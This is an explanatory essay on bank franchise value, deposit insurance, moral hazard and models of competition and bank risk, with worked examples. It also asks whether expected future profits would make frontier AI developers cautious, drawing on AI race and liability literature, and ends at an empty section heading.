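# Bank franchise value and risk-taking, and whether the same mechanism restrains AI developers

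## What is a bank's franchise value, and why compare an AI developer to a bank?

A bank's franchise value, also called its charter value, is the present value of the future profits it can earn only if it stays in business. Since the 1980s, some economists have argued that a bank with a profitable, protected business takes fewer risks because it would lose that business if it failed. By this argument, competition encourages risk-taking because it reduces the bank's expected profits. Other economists think competition makes banks safer, chiefly because cheaper loans make borrowers less likely to default. The evidence is divided.

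If the prospect of future profits restrains banks, it might also restrain frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company might, for example, test a model for another three months instead of releasing it now. Whether this happens depends on how banks lose money, who pays for the losses, and how much of this also applies to AI developers.

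### Who pays when loans go bad

Suppose a bank has lent 100. It raised 92 of this from depositors, who can ask for their money back, and 8 from its shareholders. The 8 is the bank's equity, which is what the shareholders would have left if the bank collected every loan and repaid every depositor. Now suppose borrowers default on 20 of the 100 and the bank recovers none of it.

| | Before | After |
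|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 80 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 92 |
| Equity | 8 | 0, with 12 missing |

The first 8 of the loss wipes out the shareholders' investment. They bear none of the other 12 because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Without insurance, the depositors would lose the 12. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, insures each depositor for at least $250,000 per bank, so if every account is under the limit, the FDIC pays the 12.

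This can make risky loans better for shareholders even when they are worse overall. For example, safe loans might bring in 105 by the end of the year, while riskier loans would bring in either 120 or 80 with equal probability, for an average of 100. Shareholders keep only what remains after the bank repays its depositors 92, ignoring interest. They would get 13 from the safe loans, but an average of 14 from the risky ones, since they would get 28 half the time and nothing the other half. When the risky loans bring in only 80, the insurer covers the shortfall of 12, so it pays 6 on average. Choosing the risky loans therefore reduces total value by an average of 5 while increasing the shareholders' average return by 1.

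Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to take risks whose losses fall on someone else. Deposit insurance makes it worse because insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money. If the insurer charges every bank the same rate, taking more risk also doesn't raise a bank's premium. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that such a fixed-rate system cannot survive without regulation. Formal insurance may not be the underlying cause, though. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) point out in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that financial crises have hit countries with and without it, and report the view that governments will rescue depositors in a crisis either way.

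At the end of March 1985, about a month before regulators closed it, Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California had a book equity of minus $58 million, but its shares were still worth $19 million. In *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares*, Thomson (1987) attributed the share price to regulators letting insolvent institutions stay open. He thought it fairly clear that hidden gains on the association's assets did not explain it. As long as the association stayed open, its shareholders stood to gain from any recovery, while others would bear further losses.

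### Where franchise value comes from

The bank in the example lasts one year, but a real bank hopes to stay open after that. If its later years are worth another 10 to the shareholders, an even chance of closure costs them 5 on average, far more than the 1 they gain by gambling, so they prefer the safe loans. Hellmann and colleagues describe franchise value as intangible capital because it can discourage gambling as equity does, although it doesn't appear on the balance sheet. In their model, the regulator revokes the franchise of any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full, so a bank that gambles and loses also loses its business.

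Much of this value is rent, meaning profit above what competition would allow. Limits on entry and branching keep new banks out of a market and existing banks out of each other's towns. Ceilings on deposit rates, which US regulators imposed through Regulation Q, stop banks from bidding away one another's margins. Without a ceiling, every bank is tempted to draw deposits from its neighbours by offering slightly more than they do. Japan passed a law in 1947 with much the same purpose as the US ceilings.

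Other sources have less to do with protection. Thomson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, listed five for thrifts, the savings institutions that lend mainly for homes:

- relationships with long-standing customers, who cost less to serve;
- openings for future business that depend on the thrift's own expertise;
- rents from branching laws and other limits on competition;
- subsidised loans from the Federal Home Loan Bank Board;
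- federal deposit guarantees that cost the thrift less than they are worth.

Customers can also leave. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2025), in *Deposit Franchise Runs*, attribute the value of a deposit business to the below-market interest rates that banks pay, and note that this value disappears if the depositors leave. In their account, that risk can itself set off a run by uninsured depositors, even at a bank whose assets are easy to sell.

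Underpriced insurance fits awkwardly on Thomson's list. A bank loses it on closing, so it belongs in franchise value, but it is worth most to the bank that takes the most risk, so it rewards the behaviour that the rest of the franchise discourages. Thomson's figures suggest that such guarantees made up a good deal of franchise value. For 43 thrifts with traded shares, he estimated how much of their stock-market value their book equity could not explain in each quarter from early 1984 to mid-1986. The unexplained part, his measure of franchise value, ranged from 10 to 35 percent. It was a smaller share of the total when the market put a higher value on each dollar of book equity, as one would expect if government guarantees were a large part of it. The estimates are rough, because in five of the ten quarters he could not statistically distinguish the unexplained part from zero, and the sample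 held only the larger thrifts. Later work on US banks by Weill and co-authors uses "franchise value" only for what comes from profitability and counts government guarantees separately.

### The failures of the 1980s

Under the rules in force from the 1930s, US banks had insured deposits, capped deposit rates and considerable protection from competition with one another, and for decades few of them failed. That protection then eroded. When market interest rates were high, savers moved their money into money market funds, which had no rate caps. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 phased out the caps on deposit rates, as SouthState Correspondent's *You need to understand these reasons for bank consolidation* (2025) recounts. States lifted restrictions on branching within their borders, and banks also faced competition from thrifts and foreign banks, according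 to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (1997). Failures then rose, averaging 200 banks a year from 1986 to 1990 and peaking at 221 in 1988, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A Citizen’s Guide To Banking Reform*. So many thrifts failed that the fund insuring their deposits collapsed. Hellmann and colleagues cite an estimate of $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of GDP, for the losses of the savings and loan crisis.

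Economists were puzzled that fixed-rate insurance had given banks a reason to gamble for about fifty years, yet the system seemed to work remarkably well for most of that time. Keeley proposed that franchise value had restrained banks until competition eroded it, and that they then took on riskier assets and held less capital. He tested the idea on US data. The general claim, now known as the competition-fragility view, is that too much competition erodes profits and franchise value and can lead to excessive risk-taking (Corbae 2024).

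The timing fits other explanations too. Thrifts held large stocks of fixed-rate mortgages, which lose market value when interest rates rise, and a thrift that has already lost its equity has a motive to gamble whatever its competitors do. Deregulation can also give banks new ways to take risks while cutting their profits, as Hellmann and colleagues say of East Asia in the 1990s. More competition also does not mean more banks. By Corbae's count, the number of US banks fell from 11,000 in 1984 to 5,000 in 2018, while the four largest banks' share of assets rose from 16 to 44 percent.

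### An AI developer in the bank's place

Although a frontier developer has no depositors, its franchise value could be the future profits it expects from staying at or near the front of the field. If its lead is durable and it expects a disaster to end that lead, it has a selfish reason to be cautious. If rivals can match each new model within months and prices fall towards cost, it has little future profit to lose, and under the competition-fragility view we would expect it to be reckless.

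Scholars disagree about which of these describes the industry. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, expect advances to become commodities quickly, because open-source developers keep releasing models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier, trained at a fraction of the cost. In one future they describe, the industry has huge revenues and very thin margins. They do see a case for letting AI companies keep some market power, but it rests on innovation, not safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list reasons why an early lead might last: user data that improves the model, a developer's use of its own models to build the next ones, and the cost to customers of switching. In their model, however, the advantage of being first can also push companies to release too early. A bank sheltered from competition already has its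 franchise and only needs to avoid losing it, whereas an AI developer may still have to win much of its own, in which case a more valuable franchise is a reason to hurry.

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that an AI model could harm people who had no dealings with its developer, for example by helping someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Nothing limits that damage to the amount the developer has borrowed. An outsider also paid when the example bank failed, but it was an insurer that had agreed to take on the risk, and it could lose no more than the 92 the bank owed. The International AI Safety Report (2026) treats harm to third parties as an ordinary market failure, because companies have weak incentives to prevent it, especially when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

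In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, or Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, since a company can be able to pay for most product failures and still have nothing close to $16 trillion.

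The banking mechanism can still work when the harm falls on outsiders. The example bank's owners never cared about the insurer's 12, but they were restrained by the 10 they stood to lose themselves. A developer indifferent to strangers could hold back a model for the same reason. But bad loans lead straight to a bank's closure because they leave it unable to repay its depositors, whereas a model can seriously harm people outside the company while its customers keep paying. The developer's possible loss is also capped at the value of its business, so a developer with a business worth 100 can lose at most 100, whether the harm comes to 50 or 50,000.

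### Who has made the comparison

Nobody seems to have applied the franchise-value argument to AI developers, though writers have borrowed other ideas from finance. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader, likened frontier labs to pre-2008 trading desks. He proposed that labs hold capital in proportion to the risk of their models, ranging from 1–3 percent of revenue for narrow, formally verified systems to 35 percent or more for powerful, opaque ones. A commenter objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas AI labs do not lend to anyone. Chatwell granted that the non-financial dangers matter more, but defended capital rules as probably the only means policymakers have to pressure labs.

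Friedman proposes that the whole industry cover damages that one firm cannot pay. The idea borrows from state insurance guaranty funds and the FDIC's risk-based charges. The West Hawaii Today opinion piece *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024) compares AI labs to a risky bank that regulators had to keep afloat, and Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* compares the AI boom to the housing bubble. These comparisons concern who should pay after a failure, or how much a company should set aside beforehand. They don't address whether the profits a developer expects would make it careful.

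The closest work on that question comes from game theory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits but do them no other harm. Even so, if the risk is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, while there is still an equilibrium in which they hold back. A lower discount rate, which makes future profits count for more, also favours holding back. This is very close to the franchise-value mechanism, but the paper's survey of related work covers research races, AI races and continuous-time games, and cites no banking papers. Choi and colleagues cite none either. A comparison of the two industries therefore has to combine literatures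 that developed separately.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, makes an argument about AI similar to the competition-fragility view. It models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. In the model, adding firms leads to more speed and less safety, and above a critical number, firms race even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Short of a general panic, a bank that turns down a gamble keeps its franchise even if a rival fails, whereas a careful AI developer could lose its whole business because of a rival's mistake.

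## How does the fear of losing its franchise restrain a bank?

Marcus (1984) argued in *Deregulation and bank financial policy* that a bank's owners may do best by being extremely cautious, because they would lose its valuable franchise if it became insolvent. Under the standard view in the early 1980s, which left out this loss, a bank paying a flat insurance premium could maximise its value by taking extreme risks at the insurer's expense. Marcus agreed that risk becomes more attractive as franchise value falls. He warned that US deregulation could increase insolvencies by making it easier for new banks to enter the market and so reducing franchise value, unless other policies offset this effect.

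Keeley later made a similar argument. *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Suarez, 1994) describes both theories as simple one-period models that take franchise value as given. These models can explain why a bank might be careful, but not where franchise value comes from or how much a bank needs.

### Why banks tend to extremes

If we ignore interest, shares in the bank with 92 of deposits and 8 of equity resemble a call option, which lets its holder buy something at a fixed price but doesn't require it. An option becomes more valuable when outcomes vary more, because the holder gains when good outcomes get better but doesn't bear the extra losses when bad ones get worse.

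If the franchise is worth 10, the shareholders keep all of it as long as the assets cover the deposits, even barely, and lose all of it otherwise. An unusually good year doesn't make it larger. For a bank that starts out solvent, more risk can therefore only reduce the average franchise value that the shareholders keep.

Now let the owners choose how much risk to take. The assets are worth 100 today, and at the end of the year they will be worth either 100 + s or 100 − s, with equal probability. A larger s means more risk, but the average is always 100.

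| s | Average payout on equity | Average franchise value kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 20 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| 30 | 19 | 5 | 24 |

Moderate risk is the worst choice for the owners. At s = 10 they already have an even chance of losing the franchise, but the insurer would cover a loss of only 2. After that, raising s further costs them nothing and increases their payout, so they will either keep s at 8 or below or raise it as far as supervisors allow. If supervisors can hold s to 15, gambling gets the owners at most 16.5, so they prefer safety. If the limit is 30, they go to 30 unless the franchise is worth at least 22.

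*On Flexibility, Capital Structure, and Investment Decisions for the Insured Bank* (Ritchken, Thomson and colleagues, 1991) finds the same pattern in a more general one-period model that includes Marcus's as a special case. The bank divides its money between a riskless asset and a risky one. As long as the risky part is no larger than the owners' capital, its size makes no difference, because the bank would survive even if that part became worthless. If the owners exceed that limit at all, they do best by putting everything into the risky asset. A bank that is already insolvent always takes the most risk it can. It may even choose an investment that loses money on average, if its returns vary enough.

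The all-or-nothing pattern is weaker if the bank can adjust its portfolio before the next inspection. In one example, a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 99 and a franchise worth about 6. The risky asset gains or loses 20 percent each period, with equal probability, and the inspector comes after two periods. If the bank begins with everything or nothing in the risky asset, its equity is worth 13.47. If it begins with seven-eighths, its equity is worth 13.71. A bad first period then leaves it with 82.5, and if it moves everything into the risky asset, a 20 percent gain brings it back to 99, just enough to pass the inspection. But the chance to adjust doesn't make banks safer overall, because as the number of opportunities increases, banks with more capital also find it worthwhile to risk their franchises, and the insurer's expected cost rises.

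### The no-gambling condition

The 10 in these examples came from nowhere. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz derive it from the profits that a bank earns each year. The version here leaves out the bank's own capital, as does Bizzotto (2016), in *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, a set of lecture notes on their model. Every year goes as follows:

1. Each bank offers depositors a rate r. A higher rate draws more deposits, and because the deposits are insured, depositors don't care what the bank does with them.
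2. The bank invests the money in one of two assets. The prudent asset returns α for certain. The gamble returns γ, which is more than α, with probability θ, and otherwise returns too little to repay the depositors. On average the gamble returns less than α.
3. The regulator inspects the bank and closes it if it cannot repay its depositors.

Returns and rates here include the original sum, so a return of 1.08 is a gain of 8 percent.

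For each unit of deposits, a prudent bank earns π_P = α − r. A gambling bank earns π_G = θ(γ − r) on average, because its owners get nothing if the gamble fails. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience: the owners value a profit of 1 next year at δ today. A prudent bank never fails, so its franchise value is the sum of all its discounted profits:

V_P = π_P + δπ_P + δ²π_P + … = π_P / (1 − δ)

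A bank that gambles every year survives each one with probability θ, so it is worth only V_G = π_G / (1 − δθ). The owners prefer prudence when V_P is at least as large as V_G. Rearranging gives the no-gambling condition:

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)δV_P

The left side is the extra profit from gambling for one year. The right side is the franchise value the bank would lose if the gamble failed, multiplied by the probability of failure and discounted because the loss would come next year. The volume of deposits multiplies both sides and cancels out, so a large bank is no more careful than a small one with the same profit margin.

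A higher deposit rate makes the condition harder to meet. Substituting for the profits and solving for r gives the highest rate at which the bank is still prudent:

r̂ = (1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δα

For example, let α = 1.08, γ = 1.12, θ = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, and let the gamble return 0.5 when it fails. The gamble returns 1.058 on average, which is less than the 1.08 from the prudent asset. The threshold r̂ is 1.044, so the bank chooses the prudent asset if it pays depositors at most 4.4 percent interest.

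| Per unit of deposits | r = 1.03 | r = 1.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit if prudent | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Average yearly profit if gambling | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Gain from gambling for a year | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Franchise value if prudent | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Expected loss of franchise value | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Choice | Prudent | Gamble |

Between the two columns, the gain from gambling rises by just 0.003, because a gambling bank pays the higher rate only when it survives, while a prudent bank always pays it. The expected loss falls by 0.027, nine times as much, because the higher rate also reduces profits in every future year. A bank with one year left has no later profits to lose, so it would be prudent only if it paid depositors back at most 72 cents on the dollar.

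The failure return of 0.5 does not appear in the condition. At r = 1.06, the insurer pays 0.56 when the gamble fails, or 0.056 a year on average, so that the shareholders can gain 0.034. If the failed gamble returned nothing, the insurer would pay 1.06, but the bank would make the same choice.

The probability of failure does matter, so rare disasters are harder to deter than frequent ones. Suppose the gamble fails only one year in twenty instead of one in ten, but returns nothing when it does. At r = 1.03, the insurer's average cost is almost unchanged, at 0.052 a year instead of 0.053. But the expected loss of franchise value falls from 0.045 to 0.023, while the gain from gambling rises from 0.031 to 0.036, so the bank now gambles. This weakens the case that the same mechanism restrains AI developers, since the harms people fear most from AI are rare and very large.

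### How competition raises the deposit rate

A bank that raises its deposit rate attracts more deposits but earns less on each one. How far it goes depends on how readily depositors move, which economists measure by the elasticity ε, the percentage increase in deposits when the bank raises its rate r by 1 percent. If all the banks are prudent and choose their rates freely, each of them pays

r_P = αε / (ε + 1)

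As depositors become more willing to switch, the elasticity ε rises, r_P approaches α and the profit margin shrinks toward zero. In the example, an elasticity of 20.6 gives a rate of 1.03, and the banks are prudent. The rate reaches the threshold of 1.044 when the elasticity is 29. Hellmann and colleagues show that above this elasticity there is no equilibrium in which all the banks are prudent, because any bank paying the rate that prudent competition requires would do better by gambling.

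A bank may start gambling before the deposit rate reaches the threshold r̂. At r̂, the bank is indifferent between the two assets only if its deposits stay the same. A gambling bank earns more per unit of deposits this year, so it has more reason to attract extra deposits. It can offer a slightly higher rate, take customers from its prudent rivals and gamble with the new deposits too. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that capital requirements alone are an inefficient remedy, and argue for adding ceilings on deposit rates.

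*Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Repullo, 2002) calculates how large a margin banks need when they can do this. In its model, n banks are evenly spaced around a circular road, with depositors living all along it. Travelling costs a depositor μ per unit of distance, so a bank can pay slightly less interest than its neighbours without losing all its depositors. Each bank earns a margin of μ/n, which narrows when travel becomes cheaper or more banks open. When a bank fails, a new one replaces it.

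Repullo finds two critical margins. In the notation used here, and still without bank capital, they are

m_P = (γ − α) / (2(h − 1)) and m_G = h × m_P, where h = √[(1 − δθ) / (θ(1 − δ))]

If the margin is at least m_P, there is an equilibrium in which every bank is prudent. If it is at most m_G, there is an equilibrium in which every bank gambles. In the example, m_P is about 0.044 and m_G is about 0.064. The threshold of 1.044 corresponds to a margin of 0.036, so prudence requires a larger margin when a bank can take rivals' customers. At a margin of 0.04, a bank would not gamble with its existing deposits, but it would raise its rate from 1.04 to 1.06, attract 50% more deposits, and gamble with all of them.

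Between 0.044 and 0.064, both equilibria exist, and what a bank does depends on what it expects the others to do. Take a margin of 0.05:

- If all the banks are prudent, they pay depositors 1.03. A bank that decided to gamble would raise its rate to 1.05 and attract 40 percent more deposits. Its profit for the year would rise by 0.038 on average, but its expected loss of franchise value is 0.045, so it stays prudent.
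- If all the banks gamble, they pay 1.07. A bank that decided to be prudent would cut its rate to 1.05, lose 40 percent of its deposits and earn 0.018 that year instead of 0.045. In exchange it would avoid an expected loss of 0.021, which isn't enough, so it gambles like the rest.

The franchise is worth 0.24 in the second case instead of 0.50, because each bank expects to lose it eventually. Insured depositors do nothing to stop this.

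When both equilibria exist, Repullo assumes that banks will play the prudent one because it is worth more to them. Hellmann and colleagues also assume that banks will be prudent whenever a prudent equilibrium exists. These assumptions are optimistic, because banks that are already gambling cannot reach the prudent equilibrium unless many of them change together.

This restraint depends partly on what happens after a bank fails. Repullo cites a model by Perotti and Suarez (2002) in which nobody replaces a failed bank, so the survivors earn more and each bank has another reason to outlast its rivals. The link between competition and risk doesn't depend on the circular road or on banks that live forever. By Repullo's account, Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, get a similar result from a static model of competition for deposits.

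### Why the change can be sudden

Suarez also derives franchise value inside his model, but his bank has a local monopoly on deposits and can choose any level of risk up to a legal limit. The value v of an open bank satisfies

v = Π + Φv / (1 + i)

where Π is this year's expected profit, Φ is the probability that the bank survives the year, and i is the interest rate. More risk can raise Π, but it lowers Φ, and a lower Φ costs more when v is large. Under perfect competition v is zero, so the threat of closure has no effect at all.

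As in the one-period models, the owners choose one of two extremes. Above a critical value of v they take no risk, and below it they take as much as the law allows while holding as little capital as they can. A bank's incentive to protect its franchise can therefore weaken steadily for years without visibly affecting its behaviour, until one more small change makes it switch to maximum risk. Higher interest rates push it towards the switch because they make future profits worth less today. Weaker market power and looser limits on risk also push it in that direction.

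Share prices may not give any warning. If the regulator loosens the limit on risk, the gamble becomes more valuable while the safe policy is worth the same as before, so a bank's value can rise as it switches to gambling. Banks differ in market power, so they would not all switch at once, and the industry as a whole might change more smoothly.

Suarez thinks his model could explain why the savings and loan crisis came so suddenly after decades of calm. Competition had grown, regulators had loosened their rules and real interest rates had risen, all of which favour gambling in the model. But the thrifts' losses on fixed-rate mortgages could also explain the timing, so the timing doesn't show that the owners turned to gambling for the reasons in his model.

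### What the restraint depends on

The bank in the example is prudent at r = 1.03, but not by a wide margin. Its owners have a discount factor of 0.9, which means they discount future profits by about 11 percent a year. They would gamble if that rate were 17 percent.

The profits also have to last. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a new technology or a stronger rival wipes out the business, however carefully the bank behaves. The owners then value future profits less, as impatient owners would, because they are less likely to receive them. The franchise value falls from 0.50 to 0.34 and the expected loss from gambling falls to 0.029. That is less than the gain of 0.031, so the bank gambles even though its profits this year are as high as before.

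Somebody also has to notice the failure and act on it. The regulator in Hellmann and colleagues' model cannot see what a bank invests in, but always detects insolvency. If only two in three failed banks lost their franchises, the expected loss at r = 1.03 would fall from 0.045 to 0.030, and gambling would pay.

In practice, regulators have often been slower than this, as they were with Beverly Hills Savings and Loan. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Bennett argued that the FDIC's failure to close institutions before they became insolvent added a sizeable subsidy to risk-taking. This subsidy gave shareholders a claim worth more than the institution's recorded net worth.

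Even a rule that looks strict can remove the restraint. Suarez considers a regulator who lets the owners of an insolvent bank keep it if they cover the shortfall. When they do, the depositors get their money and the insurer pays nothing. But the owners will pay only when the shortfall is smaller than the value of the franchise, and will leave larger losses to the insurer.

The bank in the earlier example has 92 of deposits and 8 of equity. If its franchise is worth 15 and it takes no risk, its owners have 23. If it gambles, its assets will be worth 130, 110, 90 or 70, with equal probability.

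| Assets at the end of the year | Owners' total if insolvency means closure | Owners' total if they may pay the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 53 | 53 |
| 110 | 33 | 33 |
| 90 | 0 | 13 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 21.5 | 24.75 |

When insolvency means closure, the gamble is worth less than 23, so the owners avoid it. When they may pay the shortfall, a result of 90 costs them 2 and they keep a franchise worth 15. They now lose the franchise only in the worst result, and the insurer bears most of that loss. The gamble is worth more than 23, so they take it. Suarez proves that if the interest rate is high enough relative to the bank's market power, a bank with this option always takes the most risk allowed, whatever the capital requirement and the limit on risk.

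If a government will not let a large bank fail, the bank's owners no longer face the threat of losing its franchise. In Suarez's model, such a bank takes the maximum risk however profitable it is, because its profits no longer depend on staying solvent. Suarez proposes that the regulator take over an insolvent bank, keep it running if it is worth saving, and sell it to new shareholders, with the old ones receiving nothing for the franchise. The bank can then survive while its owners still have a reason to limit risk, because they lose the franchise if it becomes insolvent.

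In all of these models, the bank alone chooses how much risk to take, so a wider profit margin can only make it more careful. If borrowers choose the risk instead, a bank that uses its market power to charge them higher interest may make them more likely to default.

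## When does competition make banks safer, or a franchise make them riskier?

The competition-stability view holds that more competition makes banks safer. The main argument for it is that a bank with market power charges borrowers more interest, which pushes them towards riskier projects. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) used this argument in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* to challenge models like that of Hellmann and colleagues, in which banks compete only for deposits. They called such models fragile because the models omit mechanisms by which less competition makes banks riskier.

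In an earlier working paper, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), De Nicolo and Boyd complained that the older theory had turned regulators and central bankers against competition and led them to encourage mergers when banks were in trouble.

### How a higher loan rate makes borrowers riskier

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, set out the borrower's problem in a simple form. A borrower with no money takes a loan of 1 to fund a project, and chooses the project's probability of failure, p. If the project succeeds, it makes a profit of α(p), from which the borrower pays interest r. If it fails, the borrower gets nothing and owes nothing more. Riskier projects make more when they succeed, so α(p) rises with p. The borrower solves

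max over p of (1 − p)(α(p) − r)

Here p is the borrower's probability of default, and r is the interest rate on the loan, not on deposits. Later sections use p for a different probability.

In their numerical example, α(p) = 0.98 + p. Take a borrower with a loan of 100 who is comparing two projects:

| | 2% chance of default | 6% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest if the project succeeds | 100 | 104 |
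| Borrower's average profit at 2% interest | 96.04 | 95.88 |
| Borrower's average profit at 10% interest | 88.20 | 88.36 |

The borrower prefers the safer project at 2 percent interest and the riskier one at 10 percent. The borrower pays interest only if the project succeeds, so the extra 8 in interest costs 7.84 on average with the safer project and 7.52 with the riskier one.

A borrower who can choose any level of risk will increase p until

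(1 − p)α′(p) = α(p) − r

The left side is the average gain from making the project slightly more profitable when it succeeds. The right side is what the borrower loses if it fails. A higher r reduces the right side, so the borrower accepts more risk. In the example this gives p = 0.01 + 0.5r, so the two projects in the table are the borrower's best choices at 2 and 10 percent interest.

The reasoning behind the no-gambling condition also applies to borrowers. A borrower who pays more for a loan has less to lose, just like a bank that pays more for deposits. *Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk* (De Nicolò and Lucchetta, 2009) describes Boyd and de Nicoló's model in these terms. Competition raises deposit rates, which reduces banks' franchise value, but it also lowers loan rates, which increases borrowers' expected profits and, under fairly standard assumptions, makes them safer.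 Because all borrowers default together in this model, a bank fails exactly when its borrowers do, so the bank becomes safer too.

In the original model, banks can only make loans. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) lets them buy riskless bonds too. Once there are enough banks, more competition still makes failure less likely. But if there are very few, they may make no loans at all. Such a bank would want to charge loan rates at which borrowers would be so likely to default that lending would endanger its profits on deposits, so it buys only bonds and cannot fail. A deposit franchise can therefore make a bank extremely cautious even in this model, and enough new competitors will end that caution.

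De Nicolò and Lucchetta extend the argument by letting people choose whether to run a bank or put their money in one. Their bankers can make success more likely through effort, and they work harder when the bank would earn more from succeeding. If the deposit rate rises, a bank earns less on each deposit, but more people become depositors and fewer become bankers, so each bank has more to invest. In the model, the increase in investment outweighs the smaller margin, and banks become safer. The result depends on effort being equally burdensome to a banker however much the bank invests. If the burden grew in proportion to the investment, extra deposits would give a banker no reason to be more careful.

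*Bank Competition and Risk-Taking under Market Integration* (Dam and Sengupta, 2020) shows that each step of Boyd and de Nicoló's argument can also fail. New banks in an existing market push loan rates down. When separate markets merge, however, each bank gains potential customers as well as rivals, and loan rates can rise if the merger brings in many more borrowers than depositors. A higher loan rate also does not always make borrowers riskier. It can make them safer when projects have diminishing returns to investment, depending on how quickly those returns diminish. Dam and Sengupta conclude that economists' disagreement is inherent in the problem.

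### Fewer defaults, but less income to cover them

If borrowers don't all default together, a bank can use the interest from good loans to cover its losses on bad ones. Competition reduces this interest. Martinez-Miera and Repullo call this the margin effect, and it works against the improvement in the borrowers' behaviour.

Their banks have insured deposits and no capital, and pay depositors no interest, so the loan rate r is also the bank's margin. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses the interest and a fraction λ of the loan. If a share x of its borrowers default, it earns r(1 − x) − λx per unit lent. It therefore fails when

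x > r / (r + λ)

With λ at 0.45, a bank that charges 10 percent interest on its loans can survive defaults by 18 percent of its borrowers, while a bank that charges 2 percent can survive defaults by only 4.3 percent.

How often defaults exceed this limit depends on how closely they are linked. Each project in the model depends partly on a shock that affects every borrower, such as a recession, and partly on the borrower's own luck. A correlation ρ of 0 means that only luck matters, and a correlation of 1 means that only the common shock does. If x̂ is the largest share of defaults the bank can survive, and N is the cumulative normal distribution, then

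probability of bank failure = N( [N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) N⁻¹(x̂)] / √ρ )

At a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Loan rate | Borrower's chance of default | Defaults the bank can survive | Bank's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 57% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 11% | 31% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 20.8% |

Martinez-Miera and Repullo chose these parameters to illustrate the possible patterns, not to be realistic. As the loan rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, borrowers default much less often and the bank becomes safer. As the rate falls further, borrowers keep getting safer, but the bank's income shrinks faster than its losses. By the last row, the bank is five times as likely to fail as it was at 20 percent.

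More banks mean lower loan rates, which lead borrowers to take less risk but also reduce banks' margins. As the number of banks grows, the probability of failure first falls and then rises. In the example, it is lowest with three banks. If borrowers respond twice as strongly to the loan rate, the safest number rises to about ten. If they don't respond at all, a monopoly is safest, because adding banks then only reduces margins.

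When there are very many banks, the margin effect is always the larger one unless the correlation is exactly 0 or 1. Because the insurer bears the losses in bad years, a bank gains from lending at any rate above what it pays depositors. With enough competitors, the loan rate therefore falls almost to the deposit rate. Some borrowers default even when they pay almost no interest (1 percent of them in the example), and the bank no longer earns enough on its other loans to cover those losses. As the number of banks grows without limit, the probability that a bank fails approaches 1.

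If defaults are perfectly correlated, either every borrower repays or none does. The bank never has interest from good loans to cover losses on bad ones, so the margin doesn't matter, and Boyd and de Nicoló's result holds for any number of banks. If defaults are uncorrelated, a bank with many borrowers knows almost exactly how many will default each year. It charges enough interest to cover those losses and never fails, however many competitors it has.

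Boyd and de Nicoló could still be right about real markets if defaults were closely linked, because the safest number of banks rises above 100 as the correlation approaches 1. But under the international capital rules known as Basel II, regulators assume much lower correlations, between 0.12 and 0.24 for loans to companies. In that range, the example suggests that further competition becomes dangerous even with fairly few banks, though the exact number depends heavily on how borrowers respond to interest rates, which the model takes as given.

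The relationship between competition and the chance of bank failure is still U-shaped when banks have franchise value. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, letting surviving banks stay open and earn future profits makes them safer at almost every level of competition. Each bank protects its franchise by lending more when there are few banks, which lowers loan rates and makes borrowers safer, and by lending less when there are many, which preserves the margin. At the bottom of the U, a small change in lending has no effect on the chance of failure, so the franchise makes no difference.

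### When the bank can choose different borrowers

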